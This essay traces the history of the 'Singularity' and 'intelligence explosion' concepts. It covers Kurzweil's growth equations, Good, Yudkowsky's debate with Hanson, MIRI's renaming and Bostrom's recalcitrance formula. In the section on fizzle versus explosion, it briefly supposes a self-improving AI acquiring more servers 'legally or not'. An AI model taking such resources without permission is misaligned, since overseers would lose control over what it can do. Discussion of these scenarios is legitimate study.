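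They still meant different things by "Singularity". The bulletin defined it, as Vinge had, as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. For Kurzweil it was the steepest stretch of a growth curve. Yudkowsky later sorted such views into separate schools.

### The law and its equations

The model in the 2001 essay starts with three quantities:

- *V* is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money.
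- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *t* is time.

Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *c*₁*W*. He also assumed that better computers help people learn how to build the next ones, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Putting the two together gives

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

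Something that grows in proportion to its own size grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data seemed to show computing power growing faster than exponentially. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines spanning the 20th century. On a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upward. Computing power for the money doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

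To explain the curve he brought in *N*, the amount spent on computing, which grows exponentially at a rate of its own, *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*:

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*) *W*

The solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*)]

This is one exponential inside another, so the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 10% a year and spending doubles every ten years. The doubling time for knowledge is seven years at first, three and a half a decade later, and less than two a decade after that. After 30 years knowledge has grown about 24,000-fold, compared with 20-fold if spending had stayed constant.

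The equations above are in the form that Kurzweil gave them in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book. The 2001 essay has the same assumptions but gets the algebra wrong in two places. It writes knowledge as a total that accumulates from zero, and on that definition there is never any computing power to produce the first piece of knowledge, so *W* stays at zero for ever. Its final formula has the form (*b*^(*ct*))^(*dt*), which Kurzweil called a double exponential. But the exponents multiply, giving *b*^(*cdt*²), a curve whose growth rate rises by the same amount each year and not by the same percentage. The slips do not affect his dates, because he took those from a separate formula, fitted to the data, that really is doubly exponential:

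calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The assumptions are more questionable than the algebra. The equations leave out people, although engineers with pencils did nearly all the designing for most of the period the equations cover. The second assumption also implies that every calculation adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. The neuroscientist David Linden made nearly the same objection to Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain, arguing that data may grow exponentially while understanding grows only linearly. Kurzweil thought his model was conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects.

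### Both loops in one equation

A single growth equation is enough to compare the two accounts:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* *I*^*m*

Here *I* is intelligence, *k* sets the pace, and *m* expresses the returns to self-improvement. Doubling intelligence doubles the speed of progress if *m* is 1, quadruples it if *m* is 2, and raises it by only about 41% if *m* is 0.5. The table uses *k* = 0.1 a year and starts with *I* = 1.

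| Years | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | – |
| 50 | 12.3 | 148 | – |

With *m* = 1, intelligence doubles about every seven years for ever. With *m* = 2, it doubles in five years and reaches infinity five years later. The three columns barely differ for the first few years, so an observer could not tell from early data which one describes the world. None of them levels off, unlike the line of machines whose gains halve with each generation.

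Kurzweil's basic law is the middle column, and rising spending amounts to a *k* that increases over time. He also considered the right-hand column, showing in the appendix that d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* reaches infinity at a finite date, a true singularity, whenever *a* is above 1. He rejected this because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fitted a double exponential.

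Kurzweil said that people spend more on computers because computers have become more useful. If so, spending depends on knowledge. Making *N* proportional to *W* in his equation makes the right-hand side proportional to *W*². This is the case *m* = 2, in which *W* reaches infinity in a finite time. He avoided this result by letting spending grow on a fixed timetable, whatever the machines could do. Solomonoff's 1985 model has no such timetable, which is why its equations reach infinity.

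Good supplied neither an *m* nor a *k*, but his argument implies a starting date, because in his account better machines feed back into machine design only when they take it over from people. Until then, the designers' intelligence stays the same from one generation of computers to the next. Kurzweil's loop needs no such date. In a piece on Edge, an online magazine of ideas, he pointed out that computers already help design computers, with people setting the high-level parameters and software working out twelve levels of intermediate design. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that the acceleration would "continue" once technology took full control of its own progress.

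Kurzweil did not think human-level AI would set off a sudden runaway. He argued that a hundred people taken from a shopping mall have human-level intelligence but would get nowhere if asked to improve it, while a hundred scientists and engineers might make progress. A machine that can pass for an ordinary person is in the shoppers' position, so he expected years of consolidation before the rapid growth. This is a fair objection to anyone who sets the threshold at the level of an average person, but it does not apply to Good, whose machine surpasses the engineers by definition.

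### What would count against each account

Kurzweil's account implies that the curve should run smoothly through events that seem likely to disturb it. He held that the economy returned to its long-run path after the Great Depression as if nothing had happened, and machines taking over design should disturb the curve no more than that. A sudden jump in the pace of progress at that point would be evidence against his account, as would several decades in which computing improved more slowly while spending on it kept rising.

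Good's account doesn't cover the price of computers, and a decade without progress before the threshold would not count against it. It would be in doubt if machines became better designers than whole teams of people and progress failed to speed up, or sped up briefly and then stalled. Nobody can run this test until such machines exist, so Good's argument is harder to refute than Kurzweil's and less informative about the present.

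The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 partly fits both Kurzweil's account and Good's. It came before any machine surpassed every human intellect, as Kurzweil's loop allows. But METR tentatively attributed most of it to AI's help with the research, which is closer to Good's argument.

### Objections to the charts

The most common objection to the law is that exponential growth always ends, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil accepted this for any single technology, whose progress follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. But he argued that a new technology then takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth computing technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He granted that matter and energy set a final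 limit, but did not expect growth to reach it this century.

Four successful handovers are decent evidence that there will be a fifth, but they don't guarantee one. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose analysis of historical milestones Kurzweil used in one of his charts, thought the whole process was itself an S-curve. If so, the steep part Kurzweil saw ahead would bring perhaps a hundredfold more growth and then a plateau.

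Kurzweil answered many critics by saying that they assumed progress was linear. He told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that when the Human Genome Project had collected 1% of the genome after seven years, sceptics predicted it would take 700 years. He thought it was nearly finished, because 1% is seven doublings away from 100%. He was right about the genome, but the example doesn't show which other trends will keep doubling. Airliner speeds increased several-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s and have hardly risen since. Kurzweil attributed this to electronic communication meeting much of the need for travel.

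Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" is weaker evidence than the computing data. It plots events from the origin of life to the personal computer, showing how long ago each happened against the time until the next one. Both scales go up in powers of ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. But the next event on the chart must come before the present, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age. Recent events therefore have short gaps whatever the pace of history. People also remember the recent past in more detail. If the gaps shrank in proportion to the time remaining before the present, infinitely many events would fall just before the chart's date, so the same chart drawn in 1900 would have put the Singularity in 1900.

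To answer the charge that he had cherry-picked his events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources, which gave the same line. This deals with his personal taste but cannot remove a bias shared by everyone who compiles a list in the same period.

Bess's *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* takes another set of Kurzweil's figures literally. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil equates the progress of the 20th century with about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and the 20 years' worth after that only seven. If the times kept halving, infinitely many such blocks would fit into 28 years, and the Singularity would arrive in 2028.

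Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does not imply infinite progress by a fixed date. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of 20 years' progress at the initial rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and total progress remains finite at every date. Kurzweil's popular figures, a century's progress in 25 years and 20,000 years' worth in the 21st century, are a little inflated. Both can be reproduced by counting each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end (for the first figure, 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100). With smooth growth, the century's progress takes about 30 years and the 21st century brings about 14,800 years' worth.

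The most important objection to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is that an exponential curve has no "knee", his word for the point where growth turns explosive. The apparent bend moves whenever the scale of the graph changes. No year on the curve stands out as the Singularity, so he had to date it by choosing a level of computing power that seemed momentous enough.

### The dates in 2026

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, which he estimated to be the capacity of ten billion human brains. A trillion dollars, roughly what the world spent on computing in a year, would buy a billion times as much, so each year people would add a billion times the capacity of the whole human race. In his appendix, he puts the $1,000 milestone in 2049, so 2045 is slightly early even by his own formula.

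The forecasts that lead up to 2045 have a mixed record.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2010 | Reached in 2013 on the standard benchmark |
| Computers read and understand documents | 2010s | About right, with real fluency a few years later |
| $1,000 buys the brain's capacity | About 2023 | Late |
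| Tiny robots scan the brain from inside | About 2030 | Far from ready |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Language models pass short versions |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

The price of computing is the best check on the law. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. Nvidia says it performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. That is less than a fifth of the 10¹⁶ that the 2005 book took as the brain's capacity, and Kurzweil's formula gives a figure nearly thirty times higher than the card's for that month. Inflation accounts for less than a factor of two. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, computing power for the money has still grown exponentially, doubling about every 15 months. But the formula also had the growth rate itself rising exponentially, which would have cut the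 doubling time from 14 months to under 11, and that did not happen.

Kurzweil expected AI to come mainly from copying the brain region by region, using detailed scans. He also suggested that computers would learn to read and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. The second idea describes quite well how developers train language models, which they do without brain scans.

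His best-known forecast is human-level AI by 2029. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he said that his first book had put it between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, and that he had said 2029 since 1999. He recalled that the date startled a conference at Stanford, where most experts said it would take hundreds of years and a quarter said never. His date has held up much better than theirs. He also has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029 under rules that call for two-hour interviews. No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November tests, so AI still has some way to go in the three years left.

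Kurzweil's claim about 2029 has also become stronger. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". In 2005 he had justified the long wait until 2045 by comparing the machine of 2029 to shoppers in a mall rather than to engineers. A machine that can do everything any human can do can also do the engineers' work, so by his own argument it could start improving itself at once. If he is right about this stronger claim, Good's loop should be running long before 2045.

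## How the Singularity Institute returned to "intelligence explosion"

After 2005, most people learned the word "singularity" from Kurzweil and took it to mean accelerating technological progress. The Singularity Institute used it differently. Yudkowsky spent some years trying to keep the meanings distinct, and between 2011 and 2013 the institute mostly replaced the word with Good's term, "intelligence explosion".

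The word "singularity" was easy to borrow because it refers to a moment without specifying a mechanism. Vinge had chosen it for a point beyond which people cannot foresee events, and almost any account of dramatic change can include such a point. With "intelligence explosion," it is at least clear what is supposed to grow.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three meanings of "singularity" in "Three Major Singularity Schools", a short post on the institute's blog. He attributed a modest core claim and a strong claim to each school.

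| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technical change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind takes an equal mind, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
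| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows quickly | Good and Yudkowsky |

He thought the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can say what such minds will have done by then. If the strong explosion claim is right, progress will have outpaced Moore's law long before 2099, because the designers will think at the speed of transistors.

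The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though less badly, because predicting that a self-improving machine will surge to superintelligence means predicting something about a mind smarter than one's own. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013, Deep Blue's programmers could foresee that the chess computer would win without foreseeing its moves. He needed that distinction because designing a Friendly AI would be pointless if people could predict nothing about the outcome from its goals.

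Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, in which nerds await some unspecified apocalypse. He thought people made it up after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. He also rejected definitions with no argument attached, such as an old Extropian one that put the Singularity at the time when technology develops fastest. Good's paragraph meets his standard because it has premises and a conclusion.

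He granted that "singularity" originally had Vinge's meaning. His own school therefore had no special right to the word, and its idea already had a 42-year-old name, "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky listed Good as an advocate, but his own version of the claim differs slightly from Good's. His example of the loop is people with brain-computer interfaces designing better interfaces, which is closer to Vinge. He also adds a condition missing from Good's paragraph, that each improvement must lead to more than one other.

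### The debate with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the strong claim with Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where both then wrote. Hanson was the economist who had also taken part in the 1998 discussion on the Extropians list. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts as an ebook.

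Hanson also expected a great speed-up. In his model of an economy that can run copies of human minds on computers, output doubles within months. But he expected the growth to spread through the whole economy. He wrote that tools help people improve other tools, and that occasionally a group of tools starts a burst of mutual improvement. These bursts usually run out, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

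Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had the right ideas years before almost anyone else and a skilled team working on them, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

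Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools made the team more productive but did not change their brains. He saw the same pattern in evolution, which produced cats that do not change how evolution works, and in science, which has advanced enormously without anyone redesigning scientists' brains. He called the part that stays the same a "protected" level, which an AI that could rewrite itself completely would not have.

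Yudkowsky explained the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, its position over time makes a straight line. If its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the curve is exponential. This is the case *m* = 1 in the growth equation used above to compare Kurzweil with Good, so the wheelbarrow example alone produces growth no steeper than Kurzweil's basic law. Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff depends at least as much on how long each round takes, which he expected to be very short for a machine that thinks millions of times faster than people. Below some threshold he expected almost nothing to happen, just as a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain would make almost no progress.

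Yudkowsky also addressed the objection that each equal step of improvement might need exponentially more work than the last. He answered that natural selection had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line, and that later gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This evidence is relevant, but natural selection acting on brains may not face the same difficulties as a program working on its own code. Yudkowsky said that such analogies were at best good for qualitative predictions. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on his own new and untested theory, while Hanson was using ideas about innovation that researchers had checked for decades.

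AI development since then has partly supported each of them. Progress has come from thousands of people and many small insights, as Hanson would have expected. But a few companies now use their models in their own research and try to keep what they learn to themselves. Hanson had listed information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from pulling far ahead, and Anthropic redacted METR's 2026 assessment to guard against such leaks.

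### Why the institute gave up the word

The institute launched IntelligenceExplosion.com in August 2011. The institute's *New Intelligence Explosion Website* (2011) described the site as an easy introduction for laymen and researchers. Muehlhauser, who built it, wrote in *IntelligenceExplosion.com* that he had modelled it on pages Bostrom kept for his own topics.

Hertling, a science fiction writer, copied the site's opening text onto his blog. The text describes a feedback loop of self-improvement that begins with a machine "that surpasses human skill at designing artificial intelligences", which avoids Good's needlessly strict definition. It says that such a machine "could" improve itself in this way, where Good had written "unquestionably".

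In 2012 Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a survey chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI might well follow, and that the result could be disastrous or enormously beneficial depending on whether people controlled it. They listed advantages that even a human-level machine would have, such as the ability to copy itself and edit its own code, so their argument did not have to start with a machine cleverer than everyone.

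That year Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, asked LessWrong readers for new names in *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*. He told them about a potential supporter who had sent the institute's summary to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves, though the summary did not mention accelerating change. Yudkowsky had met the same problem in a 2008 interview that went badly. The interviewer, John Horgan, recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

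One of Muehlhauser's own suggestions was "The I.J. Good Institute", which one reader thought sounded the most prestigious of the four. But Good's name meant little to some readers, even on a site where people often discussed the intelligence explosion. One assumed that Good had founded the institute, another suspected a charity or a religious body called the Good Institute, and someone dismissed Good as "Some guy who wrote a paper in 1965".

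Some readers defended the old name. One pointed out that Kurzweil's followers, some of them clever people who liked thinking about the far future, would find the institute through it. Muehlhauser said the name would almost certainly not change within a year.

The name changed sooner because of a sale. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a teaching organisation where Kurzweil was a co-founder and chancellor, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the conference the institute had run since 2006. The deal included the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, and it required the institute to find another name. The institute was tired of being mistaken for the university, and Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000.

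According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the money went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. After 12 years spent largely on building a movement, the institute wanted to spend much more of its income on research.

On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that the old name risked confusion with Singularity University, and that market research had led it to choose such a bland new one. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The acronym was also easy to spell and pronounce. The institute went back to "intelligence explosion" in its writing but not in its name, and the announcement did not mention the phrase or Good. A LessWrong commenter in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* was relieved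 by the change, because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

### How far the change went

Counting both terms in the institute's publications by year would show how quickly its usage changed. Four retitled works give a rough idea.

| Earlier title | Later title |
|---|---|
| "Optimization and the Singularity" (2008) | "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" (2013) |
| "Singularity FAQ" (2011) | "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" (2013) |
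| "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (draft) | "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012) |
| "Facing the Singularity" (from 2011) | "Facing the Intelligence Explosion" (2013) |

Yudkowsky's main opening statement in the debate with Hanson was originally titled *Optimization and the Singularity*, according to a LessWrong notice about the post. The ebook changes "Singularity" in the title to "Intelligence Explosion" but keeps the original date, 23 June 2008, and mentions only "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations". Its text of the post uses "Intelligence Explosion" three times, with the capitals people usually gave to "Singularity", so an editor probably replaced the word there too. Hanson's posts kept "Singularity". A historian working from the ebook would conclude that Yudkowsky was already using Good's phrase in 2008, so any count of the two terms should use the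 original pages.

"Facing the Singularity" was Muehlhauser's introduction for general readers. A comment in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* quotes its old opening, which said the "Singularity" would be the most important event in Earth's history, and asks whether it would really be more important than the origin of life. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps the sentence but replaces "Singularity" with Good's "intelligence explosion" and "Earth's history" with "our history". But the event it describes is that machines "will surpass human levels of intelligence and ability", which for Good was the start of an intelligence explosion. "Intelligence explosion" here means what "Singularity" meant in the old version.

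Another reader objected to the new title because "intelligence explosion" lacked emotional appeal, and the piece was an emotional account of Muehlhauser's own conversion to these ideas.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses the phrase "intelligence explosion" much more exactly. He distinguished it from a general speed-up of the economy or technology, which he said people by then often called a "Singularity". He then asked what would have to be true for Good's claim to hold.

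He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in it led, on average, to *k* new ones, and the number of neutrons would grow if *k* was greater than one, as in the cascade processes Good had studied. In Fermi's reactor *k* reached 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled after about 1,150 generations, which took two minutes.

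The reaction doubled this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone would have given a *k* of 0.9946, and the reaction would have stopped. If all the neutrons had been prompt and *k* had still been 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to pull a lever. The danger therefore depends on both how long each generation takes and how much it multiplies.

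Yudkowsky used the same idea to describe three possible futures for machines that improve machines:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one. The easy discoveries run out, and each further gain costs exponentially more work.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one. AI adds gradually to a world economy that has long grown exponentially, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
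- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one even when only quick improvements count. The AI can rewrite its software or get hold of more servers, legally or not, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

A simple calculation illustrates the fizzle argument. Suppose a machine's improvement is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. With 100 units of work, it improves by about 4.61 units. If it adds those units to its work, the improvement rises to about 4.65, and all later rounds together add less than 0.001.

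Yudkowsky replied by repeating his argument from human evolution. He added that people have never been able to put the gains from farming, science or computing back into larger or faster brains, as an AI could, so he did not think past economic growth was a good guide. His argument shows that an AI's growth could leave the historical trend, but not how large *k* would be. He said that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough for the sort of calculation Fermi could do.

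Writers also disagreed about how many improvements are slow. In his 2008 post "Thinkism", the writer Kevin Kelly had argued that research cannot outrun processes such as the metabolism of cells, however clever the researchers are. The Singularity Institute reported a reply from Michael Anissimov, who thought superior minds would get round this with better insight and many fast experiments run in parallel. His reply works well for problems that divide into parts, but it doesn't help much with finding out whether a drug lets people live to 120.

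### Whether the institute went back to the paper

Muehlhauser went back to Good, as his timeline and his citation of the 1970 article show. He seems to have read more of Good's writing about machines than any earlier writer who spread the idea.

Yudkowsky mainly used Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. On his website, where he told readers to "forget the word" Singularity, he credited Good with the idea that an AI could rewrite and improve itself, which describes Yudkowsky's own seed AI better than Good's machine. The 2013 report is closer to Good, describing an AI that builds a smarter version of itself. Like Kurzweil's, its quotation from Good stops before the docility proviso, although it links to a transcription of the whole paper. The report's discussion of returns also starts from that paragraph alone, although Good's guess about the value of good design, later in his paper,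 is relevant to the question.

Muehlhauser's book for general readers names Good among the luminaries who "have warned us about this". That description fits Good's views in 1959 and 1970, but his 1965 paper, from which the book takes its title, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The institute had returned to Good's phrase without adopting most of his paper, partly because its own arguments about goals had by then gone well beyond his.

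### What the phrase means in 2025 and 2026

Both terms are now widely used, but the usual definition of an intelligence explosion has changed since 1965. Good's explosion begins with a machine that is already superhuman, whereas in the newer definition the explosion produces one. EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, a reference page, defines it as an event in which an advanced AI rapidly reaches superhuman ability by recursive self-improvement. The page also gives "singularity" as a synonym, so it does not keep the distinction Yudkowsky argued for.

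*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the process further, into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI's improvements to software alone are enough for rapid and accelerating progress. A second kind also needs AI to improve chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. Forethought expects AI to automate software first, where delays are shortest, and chip production last, because factories take so long to build. This division is much like Yudkowsky's between prompt and delayed neutrons. In this account, the explosion is in the pace of AI progress as a whole. Many systems may contribute to it, and no single machine has to design its successor.

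AI companies use plainer words in their formal documents. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, has a category for "AI self-improvement", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind write about AI research and development. Unlike "intelligence explosion", these terms describe something a company can test for.

People still use "singularity" in looser writing. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay published in June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that people were past the "event horizon", that progress was "one smooth curve", and that AI's help with research was a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". These three phrases correspond to Yudkowsky's three schools. In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the world met none of several definitions of the term. One required technology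 to grow beyond human control, and he answered that people could still shut the machines off. Another, taken from an interview with Kurzweil, required people to merge with AI through brain interfaces.

Philosophers mostly kept using "singularity" to mean the self-improvement loop itself. Harris, summarising a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea, describes an AI that improves itself and is then better able to do so again. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to such criticism, separates a weak hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

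James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, has taken two book titles from Good. *Our Final Invention* (2013) comes from Good's line about the last invention, and *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses his phrase. The later book's subtitle, *When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, describes Good's ultraintelligent machine, which in his argument comes before the explosion and causes it.

People who expect Good's loop of self-improvement no longer agree that it must be quick. *What are the differences between a singularity*, an EA Forum discussion of the terms, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the institute's mathematics workshop in November 2012, thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" but expects a slow takeoff. According to the same discussion, Yudkowsky now thinks that people's ordinary work on AI may produce large enough leaps in ability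 before recursive self-improvement begins. If so, the sudden jump he fears could happen without Good's loop.

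## Bostrom and Chalmers bring the argument into academic philosophy

Until about 2010, most discussion of the intelligence explosion took place on email lists and blogs and at the Singularity Institute's conferences. Bostrom and David Chalmers did most to bring it into academic philosophy. Bostrom began writing about superintelligence in 1997 but only gradually came to present Good as the originator of the idea. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument in 2010, so that critics could say which step they rejected.

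### Good's late arrival in Bostrom's work

While at the London School of Economics, Bostrom (1997) drafted a paper on when superintelligence might arrive. He argued that it would follow soon after human-level AI, because each generation of AI would help build a better one. The draft cites Moravec but not Good or Vinge. The published version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), does not mention Good either. In it, Bostrom added that faster chips alone would speed up an AI's thinking, and that one AI could load another's skills without repeating the training.

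Most of the paper estimates hardware. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and concluded that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate, based on comparing the retina with robot vision, was only 10¹⁴. Bostrom expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and one had done so by 2005. He also guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough for engineers to copy the brain's learning methods, but AI has since advanced mostly without that help.

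Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills. This is a little more lenient than Good's definition, which required a machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. Bostrom's superintelligence also did not have to be a machine and could be made of cultured brain tissue. He excluded the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. The larger difference is in the order of events, since in Bostrom's paper human-level AI sets off the feedback loop and superintelligence is the result.

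Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) used Good's most famous line without crediting him, saying that superintelligence "may be the last invention humans ever need to make". Bostrom credited the "singularity hypothesis" to Vinge's 1993 essay and to a 1998 discussion of it that Hanson organised. His definition was nearly the same as before, but he now thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days.

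Bostrom, like Yudkowsky by then, relied on the machine's goals for safety, and argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would have every reason to keep it. Because a superintelligence could help people survive other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology, he thought the overall risk was lowest if people built one, very carefully, as soon as possible. This view was close to the first sentence of Good's paper.

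Bostrom did name Good that year in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, an introduction to the movement for enhancing people through technology, which he largely wrote. It mentions Good's 1965 paper, along with von Neumann's remark, as an early hint of the singularity idea. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) said that Good was the first to state the hypothesis clearly. He quoted Good's definition, his argument that such a machine could design even better machines, and his line that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make. Bostrom then wrote that Vinge had discussed the idea "in a little more detail".

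In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom traced the popular idea of a singularity to Vinge's "seminal essay" but suggested that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion. He quoted Good's paragraph, this time including the proviso that the machine be docile. He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also included a "collective" kind, composed of many lesser minds, so a vastly improved scientific community could now qualify.

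### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The book's main addition to Good is a formula for how fast a system's intelligence grows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for an explosion. It is useful because it separates how much work better machines will do from how hard the remaining work will be. Good's paragraph covers only the first. In the table, *I* is the system's intelligence.

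| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | The same amount each year |
| Proportional to *I* | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to *I* | Falls as 1/*I* | Infinite at a finite date |
| Proportional to *I* | Rises in proportion to *I* | The same amount each year |
| Proportional to *I* | Rises as *I*² | Slower and slower |

Bostrom argued for the third row. He supposed that a system's capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant human effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. He then let the system join in, contributing as much effort as the people did at *I* = 1 and more as it improved. With *c* as the rate that gives an 18-month doubling, this comes to

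d*I*/d*t* = *cI*(1 + *I*)

The first doubling then takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged both halves of the assumption. He pointed out that the effort was not constant: economists estimate that the research needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also denied that having millions of times more transistors had made computers millions of times more intelligent.

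His first correction matters less than he thought. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over those 43 years. By the end, each doubling took 18 times the effort it had at the start, but it also added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell about 165,000-fold. Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, so it still fell, roughly as 1/*I*^0.8. If optimisation power is proportional to *I*, the equation still reaches infinity.

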